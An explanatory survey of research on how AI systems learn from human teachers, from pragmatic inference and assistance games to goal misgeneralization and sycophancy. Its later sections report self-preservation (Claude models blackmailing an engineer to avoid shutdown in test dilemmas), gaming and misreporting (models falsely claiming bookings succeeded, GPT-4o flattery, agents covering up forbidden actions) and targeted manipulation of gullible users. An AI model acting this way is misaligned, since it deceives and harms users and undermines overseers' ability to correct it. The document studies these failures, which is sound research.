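The same calculation can help a robot decide which kind of feedback to ask for. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons, demonstrations were more useful at the start and comparisons were better for refining the result. The robot can also learn from which signal a person chooses. If someone reaches for the off switch when they could have said "a bit to the left", the problem is probably more serious than a small error in position.

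### Asking why a helpful teacher chose that signal

Pragmatic inference means working out what a speaker meant by considering what else they could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so, so the robot can infer that they want something else. The language learner that nearly matched human players at collecting coloured shapes used two simple rules of this kind.

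The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement, doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and sees a person take the pavement. The person had to do this if the grass is forbidden, but if it is allowed, someone who wasn't thinking about the robot would have taken the pavement half the time. A literal robot that started with even odds therefore gives "forbidden" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. But a person who wanted to teach the robot that the grass is allowed would have walked on it, so a pragmatic robot is more confident that the grass is forbidden.

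Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give a formula for such a teacher:

P(demonstration | goal) ∝ P(a literal observer infers the goal | demonstration)^α

The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. Suppose walking on the grass is allowed. A literal observer will be certain of this after seeing someone walk on the grass, but will give it a probability of 0.33 after seeing someone on the pavement. With α = 1, the teacher walks on the grass 1/(1 + 0.33), or 75%, of the time. With α = 5, the teacher does so more than 99% of the time. A pragmatic robot that sees a person on the pavement gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.80 if it assumes α = 1 and 0.996 if it assumes α = 5.

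People change their behaviour when they mean to teach. In the first of two experiments by Ho and colleagues, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others, the teachers, earned one for how well a partner did after watching them. The teachers tended to approach the goal from the direction that made it clearest which one it was, even though arriving there would have shown this anyway. They did so in about 1.8 of every 3 relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

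In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, knowing whether each colour was safe or lost them 2 points. Those who were just playing took efficient routes, while those who were teaching wandered through the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth between them. On average, the teachers returned to already visited squares 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times for the players.

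A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned the tile values more accurately from the teachers' paths, even though it treated the teachers as people just doing the task. A program that copied the same paths would learn to walk in circles. The teachers won as many points as the others, because extra steps on safe tiles lost them no points. In a real kitchen, detours to help a robot learn take time, so people may make fewer of them.

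### Teachers and learners built for each other

Clear demonstrations matter most when there are few of them. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, give an example in which a red and a green block are close together and a blue one is further away. A teacher who wants the blue block next to the green one could push the blue block there, but it would then be close to the red one too. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear.

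The researchers trained simulated robot arms to teach like this. After each successful attempt, the teacher used Bayes' rule to infer from its own movements which of 35 possible goals it had been pursuing. It got an extra point of reward if it was right. In situations chosen because one result could satisfy two goals, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a teacher without this training.

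The learner interprets a demonstration by working out which goal would have made the learner itself move in the same way. In this experiment, a "pragmatic" learner also earned extra reward when its own movements revealed its goal. This made its behaviour differ more between goals, which helped it recognize other agents' goals. The table shows the results with 100 demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly | Goals reached |
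|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 31% | 50% |
| Trained to be clear | Literal | 50% | 63% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% |
| Trained to be clear | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% |

With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the gap between the first and last pairs narrowed. The first pair scored 75% on inference and 93% on reaching the goal, and the last pair scored 85% and 97%.

The pragmatic learner did well even with an ordinary teacher, probably because it never assumed that the teacher was trying to be clear. The pragmatic robot beside the lawn does assume this, so its conclusion is reliable only if the teacher really is trying to be clear. The teacher in this experiment was also a program designed much like the learner, so the learner's behaviour was a good guide to the teacher's, but it may be a poor guide to a person's.

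### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, taking a teacher's demonstration literally or reading a lesson into ordinary behaviour. They prove that the pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst, though neighbouring pairs can tie:

1. a pragmatic robot with a person who is teaching
2. a literal robot with a person who is teaching
3. a literal robot with a person who isn't teaching
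4. a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching

The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a person who is teaching, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. People who teach do so to help a literal robot, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. The ranking holds for any task in which the person and the robot want the same outcome, as long as teaching a literal robot never makes things worse.

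Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. The literal robot inferred the tile values more accurately from both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant for the people who were trying to teach. These results do not support the ranking's remaining implication, that a pragmatic robot should be used whenever people are known to be teaching.

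One reason is that many of these people didn't teach as the model predicts. Only 70% of them fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In a simulation with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

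A model that predicts people better won't necessarily fix this. Suppose a new model is much better at predicting how fast people walk, which doesn't depend on the tile values, but slightly worse at predicting which colours they step on. It will predict their behaviour better overall but infer the tile values less accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen. When they gave the pragmatic robot a model that fitted the teachers much better, its inferences didn't improve. They suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. Until a designer has evidence about how a robot's users teach, literal interpretation seems the safer default.

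### Mistaken teachers

Both literal and pragmatic robots usually assume that people's mistakes are random. But many mistakes are systematic, and no learner can infer both an unknown goal and an unknown pattern of mistakes from behaviour alone.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a grid world who looks only a few steps ahead and goes to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person's mistakes are random concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In the paper's tests, wrongly assuming that mistakes were random did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Some kinds of irrationality even helped a robot that knew about them, just as a person's occasional shortcuts through a flowerbed help to show how much they mind damaging the flowers.

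A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had, as with the walker whose bad knee ruled out the short path. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) adds that in the worst case the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose a shopper buys salted peanuts, the kind she likes least, because the shop has no other kind left. If the robot thinks all the usual kinds were available, it will conclude that salted peanuts are her favourite.

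These are large errors in the teacher model, but every model will have at least small ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that, in the worst case, even a tiny error can badly mislead the robot about what a person wants. Suppose a robot sees someone set an oven to exactly 183.2 degrees, and assumes that people set the dial close to the temperature they want. This person wants 220 degrees and behaves as the model predicts, except for a quirk that makes exactly 183.2 more likely than any other exact setting. If the quirk covers a narrow enough range, it will hardly ever show, and the robot's model will be almost perfect. But the robot has seen the one setting for which the model is wrong, so it concludes that the person wants about 183 degrees.

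Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, one could invent, for any set of demonstrations, a person whose quirks would mislead the robot. The squared error in the inferred reward would be more than half the largest possible, however close the robot's model is to the person's behaviour. They think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirks would have to coincide exactly with the actions the robot observed.

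Their second result is more encouraging. It requires behaviour to respond steadily to what a person wants. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the teacher model

Here c measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward, and the model's error is its KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.02, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.08, and halving the model's error halves this limit.

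In grid worlds and a Moon-landing game, small errors in the model of the person also led to only small errors in the inferred reward, including when real people gave the demonstrations. But Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model would single out one reward function. Although their result is a good reason to keep improving models of people, it can't help a learner choose between a goal and its opposite.

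### Changing the question instead of the model

Researchers usually deal with a poor teacher model by improving it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's answers fit the model. They wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

In one study, people compared short clips of a delivery vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Methods that learn from comparisons usually assume that people prefer the clip with more points. People may instead prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by regret, which is how far the vehicle's moves fall short of the best possible ones.

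Suppose the vehicle starts 5 moves from its destination. In clip A it makes 3 moves away from the destination and collects 2 coins, and in clip B it makes 3 moves towards the destination.

| | Points in the clip | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 + (50 − 8) = 41 | 45 − 41 = 4 |
| Clip B | −3 | −3 + (50 − 2) = 45 | 0 |

According to the standard formula, someone who counts points will choose A about 88% of the time, and someone who judges decisions will choose B about 98% of the time. If a learner assumes that a person is counting points when they are judging decisions, the learner may conclude that driving away from the destination is good.

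The simplest remedy was to reword the question. Some participants saw "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording made people's answers fit the points rule significantly better. The third moved them slightly towards the regret rule, but not significantly. Teaching people to calculate points or regret had a stronger effect, and so did showing the numbers beside the clips. A real system couldn't show those numbers because the reward function would be unknown.

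Answers that fitted the learner's model better usually led to better learned rewards. One exception was the group that had learned to count points, whose answers fitted that rule well but led to worse rewards than untrained people's answers did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what can be learned about the reward from such answers. Training also didn't always carry over to a new game with a spaceship. People who had learned to count points still did so, but training in regret made no significant difference, perhaps because people were tired from the calculation.

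Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. The question instead shifted their answers significantly towards judging the decisions. Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But the wording of a question is part of the teacher model, and a designer who hasn't tested the wording is assuming they know how people will interpret it.

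### Staying unsure and choosing when to ask

In the methods described so far, the robot mostly infers a goal first and then pursues it. An assistance game combines these steps. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The assistant has to choose actions that do well on average across the goals it still considers possible. It has a reason to watch, wait or ask whenever this is likely to improve its later actions.

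Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that its user wants tea rather than coffee. The right drink is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question subtracts 1 point. Bringing tea is worth 7 points on average and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant is 95% sure, bringing tea is worth 9.5 points, so it should bring tea without asking. It should also do so at 70% if the user can exchange the wrong drink for the right one and loses only 2 points by doing so, because bringing tea is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 points.

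These calculations become very hard when there are many possible goals. Earlier assistance games had about ten goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400. In it, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

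A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even an improved version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and chooses the most promising.

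Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Those trained only to maximize reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Those that only copied recordings of people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their errors compounded. The best combined copying with planning. The one the researchers chose completed 91% of a house on its own in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people.

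The next table shows how much each kind of assistant helped this simulated person.

| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do | 240 | 2% |
| Also copies a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied a human and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If it made the walls too high and the person removed one block, it would remove the other extra blocks. The researchers didn't compare it with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game because a single move, such as a step to the left, is difficult to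 judge.

Language models can use the same approach to decide when to ask a question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a model list several things the user might mean and rate how well each fits the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. Reducing uncertainty isn't enough to justify a question, because there is no point in asking which mug someone wants if they would be happy with any of them.

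This method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences on a test of household planning, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method also did about 6 points better than asking every time. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often answered without asking first. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped. The users in these tests were language models, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that simulated the answers.

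*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) points out that earlier algorithms performed well in practice but had not been proved to learn optimal play, and that finding the best joint strategy is intractable in general. For communication games, it proposes learning methods in which one player's behaviour changes more slowly than the other's, so that the other has something stable to adapt to.

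Assistance games also depend on the teacher model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what a robot should learn from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. A wrong assumption about that strategy can make a robot stop asking too soon. Suppose the two robots beside the lawn get 10 points for a correct decision about the grass and nothing for a wrong one, and lose 1 point for each question. The literal robot is 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. It expects 6.7 points from guessing and 9 from asking, so it asks. The pragmatic robot that assumes α = 5 is 99.6% sure. It expects 9.96 points from staying on the pavement, so it doesn't ask, even if the person it watched was only walking home.

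## Whether the lesson lasts when the teacher is gone

A robot can ask its teacher questions only until the teacher goes to work, loses interest or decides that the robot has learned enough. After that, the robot has to carry on alone.

Suppose a robot's only reward for wiping the table is its owner's praise. Once the owner leaves, wiping earns nothing and still takes effort, so a robot that keeps learning should learn to stop. Children usually keep doing what they were praised for after the praise ends. For example, many still say "thank you" long after their parents have stopped praising them for it.

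Action-signaling learners, TAMER and COACH all keep what they have learned when the feedback stops. But an ordinary reinforcement learner treats missing praise as a reward of zero and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

### A caregiver who leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) reproduced the problem in a small simulation and tried a remedy. Their learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles by turning on the spot or stepping forward. Whenever it reaches a green square, a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points and a new grid appears. The learner loses 0.045 points for each step forward and none for turning.

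If the green square is four steps away, reaching it earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 points, ignoring discounting. Without the caregiver, the same trip loses 0.18 points, so the learner does best by never stepping forward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent steadily improved while the caregiver was present. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes of 20 actions each, its performance quickly fell to zero.

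The remedy is internalization, in which a learner forms its own source of reward from a caregiver's feedback and keeps using it when the caregiver is absent. The learner stores the feedback it receives while the caregiver is present and uses it to train an internal reward model, a neural network that predicts the caregiver's reward for a given action in a given situation. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner balance the training samples because otherwise the many actions that earned nothing would outweigh the few that earned a reward.

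The learner then tries to maximize

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, here only a penalty for stepping forward. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the internal model's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise, so Rᵢ replaces Rₛ as soon as the caregiver leaves. A well-trained internal model predicts about 0.4 for stepping onto the green square, which makes the four-step trip worth 0.22 points again. In the experiment, the learner with an internal model kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver never left.

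A designer could also preserve the lesson by switching off learning when the caregiver leaves, but then the learner couldn't adapt to anything new. To test this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five, without the caregiver. Agents that kept learning from their internal reward did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning, and did not differ significantly from agents that received the caregiver's real feedback on the harder grids. However, ten runs of each are too few to show that internal reward and real feedback work equally well.

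The internal model can carry over when the policy doesn't, because the model's task is easier. It only has to recognize a step onto the green square, which looks much the same with five obstacles as with one, while the policy has to find a whole route.

The method also worked when the caregiver rewarded helping. In this version, a boulder blocks another player's way to the green square, and the learner can move it. The caregiver rewards the learner when the other player reaches the square. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary agent stopped helping, while the one with an internal model kept helping in new grids.

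### When the internal reward is wrong

The quality of an internal model depends on the feedback it learned from. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the learner collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often. It had found places where the model predicted reward incorrectly, and it moved in loops to collect that reward.

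Suppose the model mistakes an ordinary square for the goal and predicts 0.4 points for stepping onto it. The learner can step on, turn round, step off and turn round again, which takes two steps and four quarter turns and earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.045 = 0.31 points. Reaching a real goal with four steps and two quarter turns takes the same number of actions but earns only 0.22 points.

This learner exploits praise the caregiver would never have given, unlike the virtual dogs that stayed out of the house, which exploited praise their teachers had actually given. A closer parallel is the Pong agent that sometimes repeated the same rally endlessly when people had compared its clips only at the start of training. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their method resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train the Pong agent.

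More feedback improves the internal model, but with diminishing returns. In the grid task, doubling the amount of feedback cut the model's squared error to about a tenth. At that rate, if 1,000 pieces of feedback leave an error of 0.01, another 1,000 would remove 0.009 of it, and the next 2,000 would remove only 0.0009. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when one more piece of feedback wouldn't bring enough benefit to be worth giving. That benefit is hard to judge in advance, because it depends on situations the learner hasn't met yet.

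A learner can also predict praise accurately and still learn the wrong lesson. In the helping task, many people would find it more natural to praise the learner as soon as it moves the boulder, since the other player can do the rest. An internal model trained on this praise would predict it correctly in every training grid, but it would also reward moving boulders that were in nobody's way. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to work out whether the caregiver approves of an action for its own sake or for what it leads to.

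### Agents that set their own goals

The learner in the grid had one goal, which its caregiver chose, but a child left alone with toys soon thinks of new things to do. Researchers call an agent autotelic if it sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them.

Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent that decided entirely for itself what to do would be useless and perhaps dangerous, while one that needs a person to supply every goal is a burden on that person. They propose teachable autotelic agents, which choose their own goals but let a teacher influence the choice. They base the idea on guided play, in which an adult helps a child explore without dictating each step. They cite education research that found guided play more effective than direct instruction or leaving children on their own.

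*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, a system that puts part of this into practice. The agent is a simulated hand in a two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies such as food and water. It can move around, grasp things and make animals and plants grow. After each episode, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved, for example that it grasped a red cat, but never gives instructions or rewards.

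The agent adds each new description to its list of possible goals and learns a reward function that judges whether a scene fits a description. To train this function, it uses the partner's descriptions of a scene as correct examples and all the other descriptions it knows as incorrect ones. Treating unmentioned descriptions as incorrect is safe only because the partner normally mentions everything the agent has achieved.

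IMAGINE then invents goals by swapping words. If its partner has said "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". It can practise this new goal without the partner because its own reward function scores the result.

For example, the partner described how animals grew but never mentioned that plants could. Animals grow when given food or water, but plants grow only when given water. At first the agent brought plants food and water equally often. Its reward function counted an attempt as a success only when it brought water, so with practice it brought water more often.

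Agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time on goals the partner never described, compared with 51% for agents that didn't invent any. Agents that invented goals and had the partner for only the first 10% of episodes also did better on these goals than agents that had the partner throughout but didn't invent goals. When Colas and colleagues spread the same number of visits over the whole of training, the two groups performed about equally. Early descriptions probably help more because the agent can practise with them for longer.

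Fewer than half of the invented goals were achievable, and the agent sometimes tried to grow furniture by bringing it supplies. This is harmless in a simulation, but a kitchen robot that knows "move the plate", "wash the plate" and "move the laptop" could invent "wash the laptop" in the same way. IMAGINE's reward function can detect whether the agent has achieved a goal, but the system has no way to check whether anyone would want that goal achieved.

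Sigaud and colleagues assess such systems with a checklist of 19 properties based on studies of how adults teach children. The properties cover the learner, the teacher and the exchange between them, such as setting goals, learning from a few examples, modelling the teacher, choosing tasks of the right difficulty and letting the learner show what it has understood. None of the three autotelic systems they examined could recognize when someone was deliberately teaching, learn by watching others, or ask why a teacher had chosen a particular signal. They also say the question of how an agent could learn whether an attitude or a nuance of language is positive or negative is largely unaddressed.

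Only one of the three, GANGSTR, met their criterion for internalization. It arranges blocks into stacks and pyramids, and learns with a tutor program that tracks which arrangements the agent has discovered. The tutor suggests an arrangement at the edge of what the agent knows. If the agent succeeds, the tutor suggests another that takes one more move. The agent remembers both and can practise them later by itself. It learned best when the tutor took part in a moderate share of episodes rather than all or none. However, GANGSTR immediately pursues every suggestion, and Sigaud and colleagues argue that a more realistic agent would need to weigh its own goals against its teacher's.

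Later systems often use language models to choose goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025) has a language-model agent estimate its own learning progress, so that it can practise goals it is getting better at instead of ones it has mastered or can't yet learn. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model picks goals for a smaller network that carries them out, and the network gradually takes over skills the system has mastered. The system can then attempt more complex goals, but the method assumes that the goals and their reward functions already exist.

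Some of this work gives the human teacher a smaller role. In *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025), one AI agent works without human guidance, exploring an environment and preparing lessons for a second agent based on what that agent still can't do. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) receives a user's requests and feedback but sets its own tasks. Its designer still limits these tasks through how the agent is built and its standing instructions, even when those instructions are as vague as telling it to be creative. These systems are better than IMAGINE at finding things to practise, but we learn less from them about how a teacher could shape an agent's choice of goals.

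### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

An agent can receive correct feedback throughout training, keep everything it learned, and still do the wrong thing in a new situation. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the agent remains competent but pursues an unintended goal.

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

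Running to the right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the feedback didn't favor either one. Running to the right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, much as more varied recordings stopped a robot arm from choosing its task by camera angle.

Success rates alone can hide this failure. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent still got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 56%, so the trained agent probably got most of those coins only because they were in its path.

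Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments resembles the mistake with the boulder. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. In a new maze with twice as many keys as chests, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, although it was never praised for doing so.

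An agent can learn to follow its teacher without learning the teacher's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. An expert partner visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and kept losing points, although its inputs included the points it had just lost, whereas an agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

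In training, following the partner and finding the right order had always led to the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to follow the partner at first, then start exploring after it lost points. The agent had never needed to learn this, because its partner in training had never been wrong.

### How far lessons carry over in language models

More recently, researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 4 AI models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could protect itself or achieve its goal by doing something plainly wrong. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all the training meant to make Claude behave well had consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

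As in CoinRun, the model's abilities carried over to the new situation better than the intended behaviour did, but the explanation differs. The CoinRun agent had learned a wrong goal that earned full reward in training. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude had instead learned too little about this kind of situation and fell back on what it had picked up from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In support, they found that Claude misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in it had a different name.

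They then compared ways of filling the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of the ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
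| A larger set with these explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to talk about it. Yet training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where training on cases like the test brought no improvement. Such training can be harmful if it makes a model pass the test without fixing the underlying problem, because developers then lose a warning sign.

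The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude produced it by drafting answers and then rewriting them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, only slightly less often than with no additional training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a test on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, though the researchers had worried that a model might memorize it without acting on it. But the models hadn't fully adopted the principles they knew, since they gave different answers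 when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less success with a similar idea. The company trained one copy of a model on documents about AIs behaving well, another on documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through the same reasoning training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about badly behaved ones behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third, which had read neither. When the copies worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read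 about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made the model more alert to the issue.

The two companies' results are hard to compare. OpenAI used different documents and deliberately left out safety training, which might have strengthened the documents' effect. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour can't fully account for the difference in results, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AIs had acted as they did.

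Lessons carry over more reliably in some recent work on specific faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems.

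Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall. Training meant to make models behave as intended often generalizes poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside these models, partly to anticipate how training will change their behaviour.

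## Learning to please the teacher instead of learning the lesson

People judge a learner's work by what they can see and what they already believe. So their approval rises when the work improves, but also when it only looks better or when their own wishes or beliefs change to suit it.

### Three ways to earn a thumbs-up

Suppose an assistant books flights, and users rate it thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of each chat. The booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant could still get a thumbs-up by doing better work and finding another way to book the ticket. It could also make its work look better by saying that the ticket is booked, or change what the user wants by persuading them not to travel.

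Suppose 90% of users give a thumbs-up if they believe they have a ticket, 20% if they hear about the error, and 60% if they decide to stay at home. Looking for another way to book succeeds a quarter of the time. An assistant that tries this, and admits it when it fails, gets a thumbs-up in 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20%, or about 38%, of chats. An assistant that falsely says it has booked the ticket gets a thumbs-up in 90% of chats.

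Now suppose half the users check for a ticket before rating and never approve if there isn't one. Lying then earns a thumbs-up in only 45% of chats, so the best strategy is to talk people out of their trips, and honest work still comes last.

Training reinforces answers that earn approval, whatever the reason. In chatbots, the best-known result is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

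### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

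A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an accurate one. Suppose the main signal scores the accurate answer 1 point higher, and user ratings score the flattering one 3 points higher. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the accurate answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points.

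The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release.

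OpenAI's account is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test how far training on ratings could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, other language models rated the conversations on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings.

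Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to say it had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.

All the users in those experiments rewarded bad answers. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users do so. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating everyone the same would have lost approval from one group or the other, so the model earned the most reward by treating the groups differently. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

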